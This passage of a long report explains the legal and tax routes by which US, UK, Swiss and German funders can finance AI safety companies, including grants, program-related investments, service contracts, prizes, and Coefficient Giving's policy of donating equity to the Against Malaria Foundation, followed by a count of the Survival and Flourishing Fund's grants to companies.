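The foundation would find it much harder to describe the $2 million interpretability study as a purchase, because the company designed the study for its own research program and the foundation would receive little except a copy of the papers. Calling the agreement a "services contract" wouldn't change that. If the IRS decided that the payment was a grant, the foundation would owe a $400,000 initial tax, as it would for any grant of that size made without the required steps. When a project falls between these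 two cases, the foundation can protect itself by following the grant procedure anyway.

The price must also be reasonable. If other qualified firms would test the five methods for about $600,000 and the foundation paid $2 million, the extra $1.4 million could be a taxable expenditure, with an initial tax of $280,000. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a defense if the foundation believed in good faith that the fee was reasonable and paying it was consistent with ordinary business care. Competing quotes obtained before the purchase would be good evidence of that belief.

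A foundation that buys an evaluation should keep:

- a note from before the purchase saying why its program needs the work;
- quotes from other suppliers, or an explanation of why only this company could do it;
- a contract that describes the work, the deadline, the price and who may publish the results;
- invoices, and a record that someone checked the work before paying for it;
- evidence that the foundation used the results.

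Paying in stages as the company delivers the work also helps, because a large payment in advance looks more like a grant. The foundation should not buy an evaluation from a company its own insiders control, because the exception for professional services is too narrow to rely on for a large technical contract.

### Offering a prize

The 2011 regulation lists prizes and awards as grants, although a prize can seem like a purchase because the funder pays only for a result. If the example foundation offered $500,000 for the first published method that reliably detects planted deception in a set of test models, and a company won, the foundation would need to exercise expenditure responsibility. The company would have to keep the prize in a separate fund and spend it on charitable work, so it couldn't use it to recover what it had spent on winning.

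If an individual wins, the foundation may need the advance IRS approval mentioned earlier. Under the regulation, the people who choose which individuals receive grants should also not be in a position to gain from the choice. That would exclude a judge who owned shares in a contestant's employer.

A public charity can run the prize more easily because it doesn't have to follow the foundation procedure. The example foundation could then pay for the prize without naming a winner. The charity should publish the rules in advance, require entrants to release their methods, and keep the judges' scores and conflict-of-interest statements. A prize doesn't help a startup that needs money to do the research.

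### Which route suits which case

| What the funder wants | Most suitable route | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A large stake in a company, or freedom to fund its lobbying | Personal money or an LLC | No deduction for the investment |
| One particular company's public research | A direct grant with expenditure responsibility | Paperwork, and no money for the rest of the business |
| Good safety research, whoever does it | A grant to a public charity that funds the field | The charity may reject the funder's favorite company |
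| A research team that doesn't yet need a company | A fiscal sponsor that employs the team | The sponsor's fee and control |
| Long-term public research next to a commercial product | A separate nonprofit | Two organizations to run, and constant scrutiny of their dealings |
| A particular test or report for the funder's own program | A service contract | The funder must show that it needed the work and paid a fair price |
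| A defined result that many teams might achieve | A prize run by a public charity | Teams must pay for their own research until they win |

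## Rules for charities in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe

Some of the charities that fund AI safety are British, Swiss or German, so the American rules on private foundations don't apply to them. A charity in England and Wales can also make a grant to a company or buy its shares. The charity's trustees, who govern it, have a general duty to further its purposes, and it can lose tax relief if its money goes to anything else. It faces no 5% payout rule, no 20% ownership ceiling and no excise tax for breaking a grant rule.

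The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators and charity law, but the tax rules are the same across the UK.

Suppose a British charity wants to put £1.5 million (about $2 million) into the example company, either through a grant for the interpretability study or by buying 5% of the shares. The trustees should first check the charity's governing document, which sets out its purposes. A charity for advancing education or science could probably fund the study, but one that exists only to relieve poverty in Wales could not.

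### When research is charitable

The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* draws three conditions from court decisions. The subject must be useful, the researchers must intend to share what they learn, and the work must benefit the public. The guidance is for universities, but a charity funding a company can apply the same conditions.

Researchers should normally share their results within six months of finishing. The longer they delay, the harder it is for the charity to show that the delay is reasonable. The Charity Commission is more relaxed than the IRS about patents, because it accepts that registering a patent can sometimes count as sharing the results.

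### Making a restricted grant

Under the Charity Commission's guidance *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, published in June 2026, a charity can give another charity an unrestricted grant if the recipient's purposes are the same as its own or narrower. When a charity gives a grant to a company, it must restrict the money to work that furthers the charity's purposes.

A restricted grant can still cover some core costs. The guidance allows a charity to pay a project's support costs, such as premises and staff, and to help an organization develop its staff, strategy or technology. It can do this for a company only if the spending helps carry out the charity's purposes. The £1.5 million could therefore pay the study's share of the rent, or a fifth of the salary of a manager who spent a day a week supervising the researchers. It could not pay for a sales director or cover a general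 loss.

Before making the grant, the trustees must carry out appropriate checks, and a company requires more checks than a charity. They should find out who runs the company, whether it can do the research, and whether they can monitor the work. Trustees can usually leave grant decisions to staff, but the guidance advises against delegating high-risk or novel ones. The full board should therefore decide on a charity's first grant to an AI company.

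The charity must also set out the terms in writing, including how the company must use the money, what reports it must send, and what happens if it breaks the terms. The Charity Commission's press release *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making* says charities must have a written agreement "in all cases." The law firm Withers objects in *Charity Commission issues new grant making guidance* (2026) that this is disproportionate for a small donation to a well-known charity appeal, but that objection hardly applies to a £1.5 million grant to a company. According to Mondaq's *Grant funding to non charitable organisations*, the 2017 guidance already required written terms for grants to non-charities.

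The guidance has no equivalent of the American separate-fund rule, though a separate account would make the spending easier to prove. The charity could pay £500,000 at the start and two more instalments of £500,000 after reading progress reports and checking invoices. If it discovered that the company had spent some of the money on its monitoring software, the trustees would have to act immediately. They might suspend the remaining payments and might have to report the problem to the Commission.

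### How much the owners can gain

As in the United States, any private benefit must be incidental. The Charity Commission's *Public benefit* (2013) defines an incidental benefit as one that, considering its nature and amount, is "a necessary result or by-product" of carrying out the charity's purpose.

The Charity Commission's *Investing charity money* applies this rule to the owners and other investors of a company in which a charity invests. Any benefit to them must be incidental, necessary in the circumstances, reasonable in amount, and in the charity's best interests. If the example company would have done the study anyway, the trustees would struggle to show that its owners' gain was necessary.

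An "incidental" benefit to a business need not be small. Under the research guidance, a business may make a significant return if market conditions require it and the public gets the intended benefit, and trustees are judged by what they could reasonably have known when they agreed the terms. A tripling of the company's value after the study came out would not alone show that the charity had given the owners too much.

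### The social investment power

Before 2016, trustees had two main legal worries about social investments, which are meant to further a charity's purposes and get some money back. In *Social Investment by Charities*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, examined whether trustees' powers were wide enough and whether their investment duties suited these investments. According to Bates Wells' *A social investment power for statutory charities and royal charter bodies*, a charity typically had one power to invest and another to make grants, and it was unclear whether trustees could combine them. Their duties to seek the best return for the risk and to diversify also seemed to count against social investments.

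Parliament responded by adding sections 292A to 292C to the Charities Act 2011. Since July 2016, most charities have had a power to make social investments, which can be loans, guarantees or purchases of shares in private companies. The charity must aim both to further its purposes directly and to make a financial return.

To count as making a financial return, the investment only has to leave the charity better off financially than if it had spent all the money. Trustees who expected to get back £200,000 of their £1.5 million would meet this test, but the charitable benefit would have to justify losing the other £1.3 million.

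Before using the power, the trustees must:

- consider whether they need advice about the investment;
- obtain and consider any advice they decide they need;
- satisfy themselves that the investment is in the charity's interests, given the charitable benefit and the financial return they expect.

They must also review the investment from time to time. A charity's governing document can remove the power, but it can't remove these duties.

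The test differs from the American PRI test mainly in how it treats profit:

| | US PRI | Social investment in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Role of profit | Cannot be a significant purpose | Can be a main aim alongside the charitable one |
| Expected return | Can be nothing | At least some of the money, except with a guarantee |
| Interest from ordinary investors | Suggests that the foundation also wants profit | Not part of the test, but may show that the company doesn't need the charity's money |
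| Payout | Counts toward the 5% requirement | No such requirement |

The power does not cover charities established by legislation or Royal Charter, including many universities. They have to rely on their governing documents or seek a new power. Bates Wells suggests that a Charity Commission scheme, a legal order changing a charity's powers, could be a fairly simple way to get one.

Trustees also have less freedom with permanent endowment, which is money the charity must keep rather than spend. According to the Charity Commission's *Charities and investment matters*, they generally can't use it for a social investment with a negative or uncertain return. Charities that have formally adopted a "total return" approach, which lets them spend capital growth as well as income, can make such investments, but only if they expect gains elsewhere in the portfolio to offset any losses.

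### Buying £1.5 million of shares

The funding round with an expected return of 7% a year suited neither American investment route well. British trustees can invest in it more easily because they can add the financial and charitable benefits together.

*Annex iii*, guidance from the UK tax authority HMRC, gives an example of this reasoning. An overseas development charity invests £25,000 in a fair trade tea business at 2% interest, when it could expect 5% elsewhere. The trustees can show that the social benefits would have justified spending £15,000 of charitable funds. HMRC would probably accept the investment.

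The British charity could do a similar calculation. Suppose investments as risky as the example company should return 12% a year, but the trustees expect only 7% from it. Over seven years, the £1.5 million would grow to about £2.4 million instead of £3.3 million. Discounted at 12% a year, the difference is worth about £410,000 today. The trustees could then ask whether they would have made a £410,000 grant for the research their investment makes possible.

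This calculation works only if the investment makes more research possible, which is doubtful if venture firms are competing for the same shares. The trustees could still buy the shares as a financial investment, but they would have to consider whether such a risky company suited the charity and whether the charity's portfolio was diverse enough.

The charity could use a side letter like the American foundation's to restrict its money to published research. Without one, the trustees would also have to justify supporting the software business, on the grounds either that it furthers the charity's purposes or that they expect it to make enough money.

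### Trustees and donors with a stake in the company

English law is less strict about deals with insiders than the American self-dealing rules are. A charity can invest in a company connected to one of its trustees if its governing document allows this, the board manages the conflict of interest, and the trustee gains no unacceptable benefit. The Charity Commission says the board should also compare the company with other investments and assess its finances in detail.

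Donors face a stricter tax rule, which the government tightened in April 2026. According to HMRC's *Annex viii A* (2026), a donor loses the tax relief on a gift if a linked arrangement brings financial assistance to the donor or a connected company. An investment counts as assistance even if the charity pays a fair price. So if the example company's controlling shareholder gave a charity £1.5 million on the understanding that the charity would buy £1.5 million of the company's shares, the shareholder would lose the relief. The rule doesn't cover fair payments for work done for the charity, so the charity could still pay the company a market price to test an AI model.

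A charity can also receive shares as a gift, as the Against Malaria Foundation has. The trustees must decide whether keeping them is in the charity's interests. If the donor can veto a sale, the donor must use the veto for the charity's purposes, not for their own benefit, according to the Commission's legal analysis.

An AI safety charity may have reason to sell or avoid shares in a developer that its trustees think is making AI more dangerous. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission*, a case about investments and climate change, the High Court held that trustees may exclude investments they reasonably believe could conflict with their charity's purposes. They must weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against the possible financial cost. A safety charity's trustees could therefore give up some profit by refusing the developer's shares, but they would need to record their reasons.

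### What a mistake costs

Under HMRC's *Annex ii*, a UK charity that spends money on non-charitable purposes, or makes an investment that doesn't qualify, loses its tax exemption on an equal amount of its income and gains. The UK has no fixed penalty like the 20% American tax on a defective grant.

If the £1.5 million grant turned out to be non-charitable, the charity would owe tax on £1.5 million of income that would normally be exempt. A charity taxed as a company would owe £375,000 at the main corporation tax rate of 25%.

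A charity with a smaller income can also lose relief for earlier years. If it has £600,000 of normally exempt income this year and £200,000 of other income, such as non-taxable grants, it loses the exemption on the whole £600,000. HMRC then subtracts the charity's total income of £800,000 from the £1.5 million and carries the remaining £700,000 back to earlier years, up to six years if necessary.

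The example company is American, and a charity that sends money overseas must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses it for charitable purposes, and be able to prove that it took them. In HMRC's example of a £250,000 school building project abroad, the charity pays in stages, reviews progress and can reclaim the money if the project fails. Trustees giving six times as much to a company should expect to do at least that, under an agreement they can enforce in the United States. HMRC revised its advice on due diligence, audit trails and evidence for overseas payments in October 2026, according to its *Detailed tax guidance for charities*.

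For shares bought since April 6, 2026, the charity must show an "allowable purpose." This means it must be reasonable to conclude that the charity invested to benefit itself and not to avoid tax, and that any other purpose was only incidental. The benefit can be financial, charitable or both. HMRC can't approve an investment in advance, so the trustees should record their reasons and any advice before they buy. They can formally claim approval afterward.

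Trustees who breach their investment duties may also have to repay the charity's losses themselves. The Commission's legal analysis mentions no cap like the $10,000 limit on the initial American tax on managers, but it says that honest and reasonably competent trustees are unlikely to be liable.

### Switzerland and Germany

Under the Swiss Civil Code, a foundation consists of assets dedicated to a particular purpose, and a public authority supervises how it uses them. It can fund a company only if doing so serves that purpose. Article 56 of the federal law on direct taxes exempts a foundation's profits from tax if they are devoted exclusively and irrevocably to public-benefit purposes. Under the article, business purposes are not, in principle, charitable, but a foundation may hold a substantial stake in a company if preserving the business is less important than the charitable purpose and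 the foundation does not manage the company. A grant for the published study fits these rules more easily than a share purchase that also finances the software. The article does not specify when buying a startup's shares counts as charitable work, so a foundation should ask its cantonal tax office before investing.

A German nonprofit company, or gGmbH, is a limited company that pursues only tax-privileged purposes, such as science and research, and can't distribute profits to its shareholders. Section 58 of the German Fiscal Code lets it give money to other organizations for those purposes, but a private company taxable in Germany can receive it only if it has tax-privileged status too. A gGmbH could not make a grant to an ordinary AI safety company in Berlin, even for a published study. It could commission the study under section 57 if it had enough control for the company's work to count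 as its own. A foreign company with no German tax liability doesn't need tax-privileged status to receive a grant, but the gGmbH would still have to prove that the money served a tax-privileged purpose. A gGmbH also generally has to spend its income within the two years after the year of receipt, so it should buy any investment shares with reserves or other assets exempt from that deadline.

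## How Coefficient Giving funds companies

Coefficient Giving has mostly funded AI safety through grants to nonprofits and universities. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it will give its shares in companies to a charity that buys mosquito nets.

### Who advises and who pays

Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and set itself up as an LLC.

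Coefficient's staff find projects, investigate them and recommend how much to give. Good Ventures is its largest funding partner, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but Coefficient also works with other donors. The legal rules depend on whose money is used, so knowing only that "Coefficient" has invested in a company isn't enough to tell which rules apply.

| Who buys $2 million of shares | Main rules |
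|---|---|
| Good Ventures, a private foundation | The PRI test or the prudence rules, and the ban on self-dealing |
| An LLC | No foundation rules, and no tax deduction for the purchase |
| Another donor whom Coefficient advises | Depends on whether the donor uses a foundation, a donor-advised fund or personal money |

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant went to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit lab, before it built one of the world's most valuable companies. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in 2017, The Chronicle of Philanthropy has reported. The grant was for general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Because OpenAI was a public charity, a foundation could make such a grant without exercising expenditure responsibility.

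Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties helped outsiders judge the decision but didn't make it independent.

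In 2019, before the three years were over, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In October 2025 the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion.

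Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI didn't entitle it to any shares. Some of OpenAI's value stayed in philanthropy because the OpenAI Foundation must use its stake for charitable purposes, but Coefficient has no say over the foundation's grants. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, more than eight times Open Philanthropy's grant. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November 1.

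The grant also gave Open Philanthropy little influence over the change. When OpenAI created the subsidiary, Open Philanthropy could probably have withheld at most the last $10 million, which was 1% of what Microsoft invested that year. It had a vote on OpenAI's board only while Karnofsky held the seat.

A funder making a similar grant today could ask for the right to stop payments if the nonprofit creates a for-profit arm. It could also require the nonprofit to publish the research the grant pays for, even if the lab later changes owners. These terms would protect the unspent money and the funded research, but they wouldn't stop the lab from restructuring.

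### Earlier investments and restricted grants

Open Philanthropy also invested in biomedical companies, including about $900,000 in Kainomyx, a startup developing drugs for malaria and other parasitic diseases. Investments like this closely resemble the vaccine example in the Treasury's PRI rules, because the likely patients are poor and few commercial investors want to fund the research.

Coefficient Giving combined a grant and an investment at Sherlock Biosciences, which was developing rapid diagnostic tests. When the company launched in 2019, it announced a $17.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and an additional investment of undisclosed size. The Gates Foundation had used a similar combination at Anacor.

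*Coefficient Giving*, a page in Fundable's investor database, lists only one investment, in the biotech company VST Bio. The page is incomplete, since it omits Kainomyx and Sherlock. None of the three companies works on AI safety.

Companies could apply for restricted grants under Coefficient's call for AI governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline. *Request for Proposals*, a listing of the call, describes funding for research, training programs and general support for organizations. According to the call itself, restricted grants to companies would be rare "for logistical reasons," which probably include the extra work of expenditure responsibility.

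### More money than staff

This extra work matters because Coefficient has more money than its staff can easily give away. The table shows how quickly its commitments have grown, using figures from Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
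| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund estimates the 2025 total at $409 million, but it counts the grants listed under two of Coefficient's funds, which are a somewhat different set.

Coefficient has sped up its grant decisions so that it can spend this much. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The money will help establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient has also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and $68 million over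 three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Twelve days would be very little time for a first deal with the example company, because Coefficient would need to check who owned the shares, whether the price was fair and how the company would separate its research from its software business. A hiring post for Coefficient's AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A $2 million company deal that took a month would use a twelfth of that year but account for at most a fifteenth of the lower estimate.

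Supporters of for-profit safety work see the shortage of grantmakers as a reason to fund companies. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if funding grows a hundredfold, the number of trusted grantmakers can't grow as much. Customers can decide which companies should grow, and startups can attract staff by offering shares.

This argument works best for products whose buyers benefit from the safety they pay for. A hospital has good reason to pay for software that catches an AI model's dangerous errors, but much less reason to pay for interpretability research that any developer can use for free. So a company may grow quickly while its most useful research still depends on donors.

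### Project Tailwind

Coefficient is also trying to create more organizations to fund. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares the organizations that AI needs with aviation's incident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors. Some of these are government agencies, but auditors are usually private firms that charge for their work.

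Manifund lists three funding ranges:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million
- **Scale:** $20 million to more than $200 million

The example company's $10 million round would be in the middle of the seed range. The names of the stages come from venture capital, but a "seed" award could still be a grant. A founder should ask early whether Coefficient expects shares, because that affects how to set up the organization and what it can spend the money on. Coefficient has no deadline for submissions and automatically filters out those that appear to be AI-generated.

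### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient announced its new policy on October 22, 2026, in the post *How we approach investing in for-profits*. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to AMF* (2026), Coefficient will normally donate any shares from these investments immediately and directly to the foundation's British charity, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies.

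The Against Malaria Foundation gives two reasons for investing. Some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens in companies, and investing lets Coefficient "return some of the value its funding creates to philanthropy." Coefficient gives the shares away to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent. For example, if it owned part of a company that sells AI monitoring software and also funded groups campaigning to make monitoring mandatory, critics could say it was lobbying for its own profit.

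Suppose Coefficient arranges a $2 million investment in the example company and the malaria charity ends up with the 5% stake. In the best outcome described earlier, the company would be sold for $600 million after the stake had shrunk to 3%, and the charity would receive $18 million. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) gives the cost of a net as $2, so the charity could buy nine million nets. If the company failed, the charity would receive nothing, but it would not lose any of its own money.

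Unlike a grant, this arrangement gives the philanthropic funder a chance to share in the company's success, because the founders give up 5% of the company. A founder might prefer to receive the same $2 million as a grant, but would then have to spend all of it on charitable work.

### How large the investments might be

According to Manifund, Coefficient thinks it will have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. A total of $300 million would average about $250 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Grants would still be its main way of giving, as Coefficient intends.

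Coefficient also expects to make only several such investments over the coming years. Six investments totaling $300 million would average $50 million each, far more than the example company's entire round. The policy may therefore matter more to established companies than to new startups, unless Coefficient makes one or two very large investments and many small ones.

### What legal form the purchase could take

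The announced policy appears to describe a purchase of shares followed by a gift. Its legal treatment depends on who makes the purchase.

If Good Ventures pays, the purchase would be hard to justify as an ordinary endowment investment. A foundation makes those to earn money for its future work, and Good Ventures would know from the start that it would earn nothing. A PRI fits better. Giving the shares away would help show that Good Ventures didn't want the profit for itself, but using the gains for charity doesn't turn an investment into a PRI. The aim of returning value to philanthropy could even suggest that financial gain was a significant purpose.

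Good Ventures would be safer if it could show that it wanted the research and would have been willing to earn no return. Its payment for the shares could count toward its payout requirement, though it shouldn't be able to count the same $2 million twice, once when it bought the shares and again when it gave them away. It would also have to treat the gift to the British charity as a separate grant, and either establish that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity or exercise expenditure responsibility.

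If an LLC pays with the couple's personal money, none of these foundation rules apply. US taxpayers generally can't deduct a gift made directly to a foreign charity, so saving tax would be an unlikely reason to choose the British charity.

Either way, the funder would give up the shares before they had much time to grow in value, so Good Ventures wouldn't spend years including a valuable but unsellable stake in its payout calculation.

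The funder would still need to negotiate the price of the shares. If it plans to give them away, it has less reason to care how many it gets, so it might overpay and enrich the company's other owners.

### Who controls the stake

The owner of shares normally votes them, so giving away the stake could also give away the funder's influence over the company. Manifund's summary of the policy doesn't cover voting rights or board seats. There are several ways to arrange them:

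- The malaria charity could receive the votes with the shares and use them as its trustees think best.
- The company could issue nonvoting shares, so that the charity got only the financial benefit.
- Coefficient could keep a right to vote the charity's shares, but it would then have influence without any financial stake.
- Coefficient could keep no votes but have a separate contract requiring the company to publish its research.

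The last option looks best for a safety funder. The charity's trustees must put its own purpose, fighting malaria, first. If a buyer offered a high price for the example company but planned to end its interpretability research, the trustees would have good reason to accept. Coefficient could object only if it had kept a contractual right to do so.

The same problem affects the right to sue under Delaware law that comes with a 5% stake. Once Coefficient gave away the shares, that right would belong to the malaria charity, which would have little reason to spend donors' money on a lawsuit about AI research.

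The company should agree to the transfer before the funder pays. Private companies often restrict who can own their shares, and if the company refused the transfer, Coefficient would be left with the stake it had promised not to keep. If the policy covers only equity, Coefficient could hold a $2 million convertible note for two years and have a direct financial interest in the company during that time.

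The words "by default" and "standard practice" allow exceptions. For example, a company might refuse to have the malaria charity as a shareholder, or the shares might carry obligations that the charity couldn't accept. Coefficient could keep the policy credible by announcing each exception and explaining who would own the shares instead.

### Should the gains go back to AI safety?

Someone who thinks AI safety is the more urgent cause might object that the proceeds from successful safety companies should fund more safety work. Under the policy, the $18 million from the sale of the example company's shares would buy mosquito nets, although it could fund nine more studies like the interpretability study.

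The loss to AI safety may be smaller than it looks because Coefficient and Good Ventures already give so much to fight malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $2 billion for GiveWell's expanded malaria grantmaking over those two years. If the donated shares eventually produced $200 million, the couple could give $200 million less to malaria in later years and spend that money on AI safety instead.

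But that would also weaken the policy's claim to independence. If a dollar for the malaria charity saves Good Ventures a dollar, Good Ventures still benefits when the company's shares rise. The policy would remove the conflict more fully if the charity received the gains on top of what Good Ventures would have given anyway. The Against Malaria Foundation has plenty of room for the extra money, as it says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. Coefficient could make the separation clearer by promising to ignore the value of the shares when it decides how much to give to fight malaria.

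Giving the shares to an AI safety charity would cause more trouble, because the charity's budget would depend on companies it might need to criticize. Many AI safety charities already depend on Coefficient. A malaria charity has no role in AI policy, so it is a sensible choice even for a donor who cares more about AI.

### Which conflicts remain

The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, that Coefficient or Good Ventures could directly profit from a company while funding work on the laws that affect it. Some people will still doubt Coefficient's independence, because philanthropists also want the charities they support to have more money. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, for example, and would presumably be pleased if a new law raised the value of the charity's shares by $50 million.

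I think this is a weak reason to distrust Coefficient's policy work. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so $50 million is 2.5% of one year's giving, and it would be foolish to support a bad AI law for that amount. Pride in its own choices may be a stronger influence. After publicly backing a company with $50 million, its staff might be slow to admit that the company's safety tools didn't work, regardless of who owned the shares.

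The policy also doesn't resolve the couple's older ties to AI companies, including the Anthropic shares they transferred to an undisclosed nonprofit. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz is heavily exposed to AI more generally, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what the couple and their organizations own.

Future donors could create another conflict of interest. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money from AI. Coefficient may then want to please people whose wealth depends on Anthropic, even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

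Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving requires its team to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't decline, and to get approval before accepting outside pay, even at market rates. Rules on gifts and pay wouldn't cover a grantmaker who had bought shares in a safety startup years earlier, or whose spouse worked there. The 2017 OpenAI grant shows why those ties matter as much as who owns the funder's shares. Coefficient should have people without such ties decide on each investment, and should publish the company's name, the amount, the owner of the shares and any rights it keeps.

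## What other AI safety funders do, and what holds them back

Coefficient Giving is much larger than the other AI safety funders, but companies can also seek money from several of the others. Some make grants to companies, while others prefer to invest or to pay people who may later found a company. Manifund describes most of these funders as they stood on November 1, 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes enough detail to show how much of its money goes to companies.

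### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF has organized grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It is a "virtual fund" in which outside evaluators recommend grants and donors decide what to pay. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor in 2026. According to Manifund, Tallinn is providing $34.10 million of that year's main round and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

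A company can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund if it is incorporated and has a bank account. The fund decides case by case whether to offer a grant or an investment. It normally funds companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, while charities can apply from almost anywhere. A company in another country may have to accept stricter terms, such as a firmer promise to publish its code, because of "US charity laws and norms."

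By default, all SFF grantees must release their funded work under open licenses. SFF makes exceptions where openness could do harm, such as for hardware that reveals whether someone has tampered with a chip.

SFF uses different channels to fund companies and charities. It has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but according to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), grants to companies come from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. SFC is not a charity, so it doesn't have to exercise expenditure responsibility when it gives away its own money.

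SFC's sample award letter, *Grant Funding Award*, is correspondingly short. The company promises to use the money only for a stated purpose and to send any reports SFC requests. It does not promise to return unspent money, keep the grant in a separate fund or avoid lobbying. The example foundation could not use this letter for its $2 million grant because the letter omits terms that the law requires foundations to include.

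Even without those rules, paying a company takes longer than paying a charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) typically gets money to a charity within about 20 business days of approval, though vetting by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. For a company, background checks and other due diligence can take one to three months. The full grant round before that takes six to eight months, so a startup short of cash would need one of SFF's faster "speculation grants," which individual advisers can approve at any time.

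### Counting the grants to companies

SFF names the legal entity that receives each grant, which makes a rough count possible. The count below covers money paid directly to businesses in the 2026 main round and excludes projects funded through a charity. Many American nonprofits have "Inc." in their names, so the count includes an "Inc." or "Ltd." only if SFF funded a specific project there and the recipient is not a known charity. A few recipients' legal forms may differ from what their names suggest.

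By this method, Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to seven companies:

| Company | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | $598,000 | Hardware security for verifying AI use and protecting models |
| Ulyssean | $338,000 | AI verification and security tools |
| Apollo Research | $315,000 | Work on scheming by AI models and on governance |
| Pronomos Capital Management | $250,000 | Education and advocacy on self-governing jurisdictions, and ideas for philanthropy there |
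| Goodheart Labs | $238,000 | AI-written community notes |
| Authensor | $100,000 | Security audits of AI safety evaluations |
| AuthorBot | $27,000 | Books that depict aligned AI |
| **Total** | **$1,866,000** | |

The seven companies account for 6% of the round's 115 grants and 3% of its $63.13 million. The example foundation's $2 million grant would be larger than all seven grants combined. Only TamperSec, Ulyssean, Apollo and Authensor clearly work on AI safety or security, and their grants total $1.35 million.

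The count misses some projects that resemble startups. Oath Technologies is due to receive nearly $3 million through Convergent Research, a nonprofit, and Softmax gets $90,000 through The Analogue Group. The count also leaves out any investments, which don't appear in the table of grants.

For the previous year, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in 88 grants. Five went to companies: Metaculus (a forecasting platform run by a public benefit corporation), Ovelle Bio, Ulyssean, Augur and Seldon Labs. Together they received $1.82 million, or 5% of the total. SFF's main round nearly doubled the following year, but its grants to companies hardly grew.

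The grant terms also seem to have changed. In 2025, all five companies received general support, which a private foundation could not have given to a business with commercial activities. In 2026, all seven grants were restricted to a particular kind of work. SFC's legal position doesn't require this restriction, but the restriction makes the grants look more like a charity's.

### Jaan Tallinn's own investments

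Tallinn has put far more money into companies as an investor. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, hoping to make AI development safer. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

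Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care." He was willing to buy shares that others wanted so that a less careful investor would not own them, which is almost the reverse of the reasoning behind a PRI. He could do this because he was using his own money.

He had doubts about Anthropic from the start, because a lab focused on safety would still add another competitor to the race to build powerful AI. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, and did not take one himself. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of them.

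Anthropic's decision not to sign the letter is weak evidence on its own, since the company said it never signs petitions. The more serious problem is that a minority investor has little power to slow a company down when its competitors are speeding up. Tallinn's money may have made Anthropic somewhat more careful, but it also helped create the competitor he was worried about.

Successful investments can also pay for later grants, although Tallinn's giving has not depended only on AI companies. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025), he reports funding $51 million of grants in 2024. His minimum for the year was $42 million, which he had set by multiplying the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether by 20,000.

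### Macroscopic and Halcyon Futures

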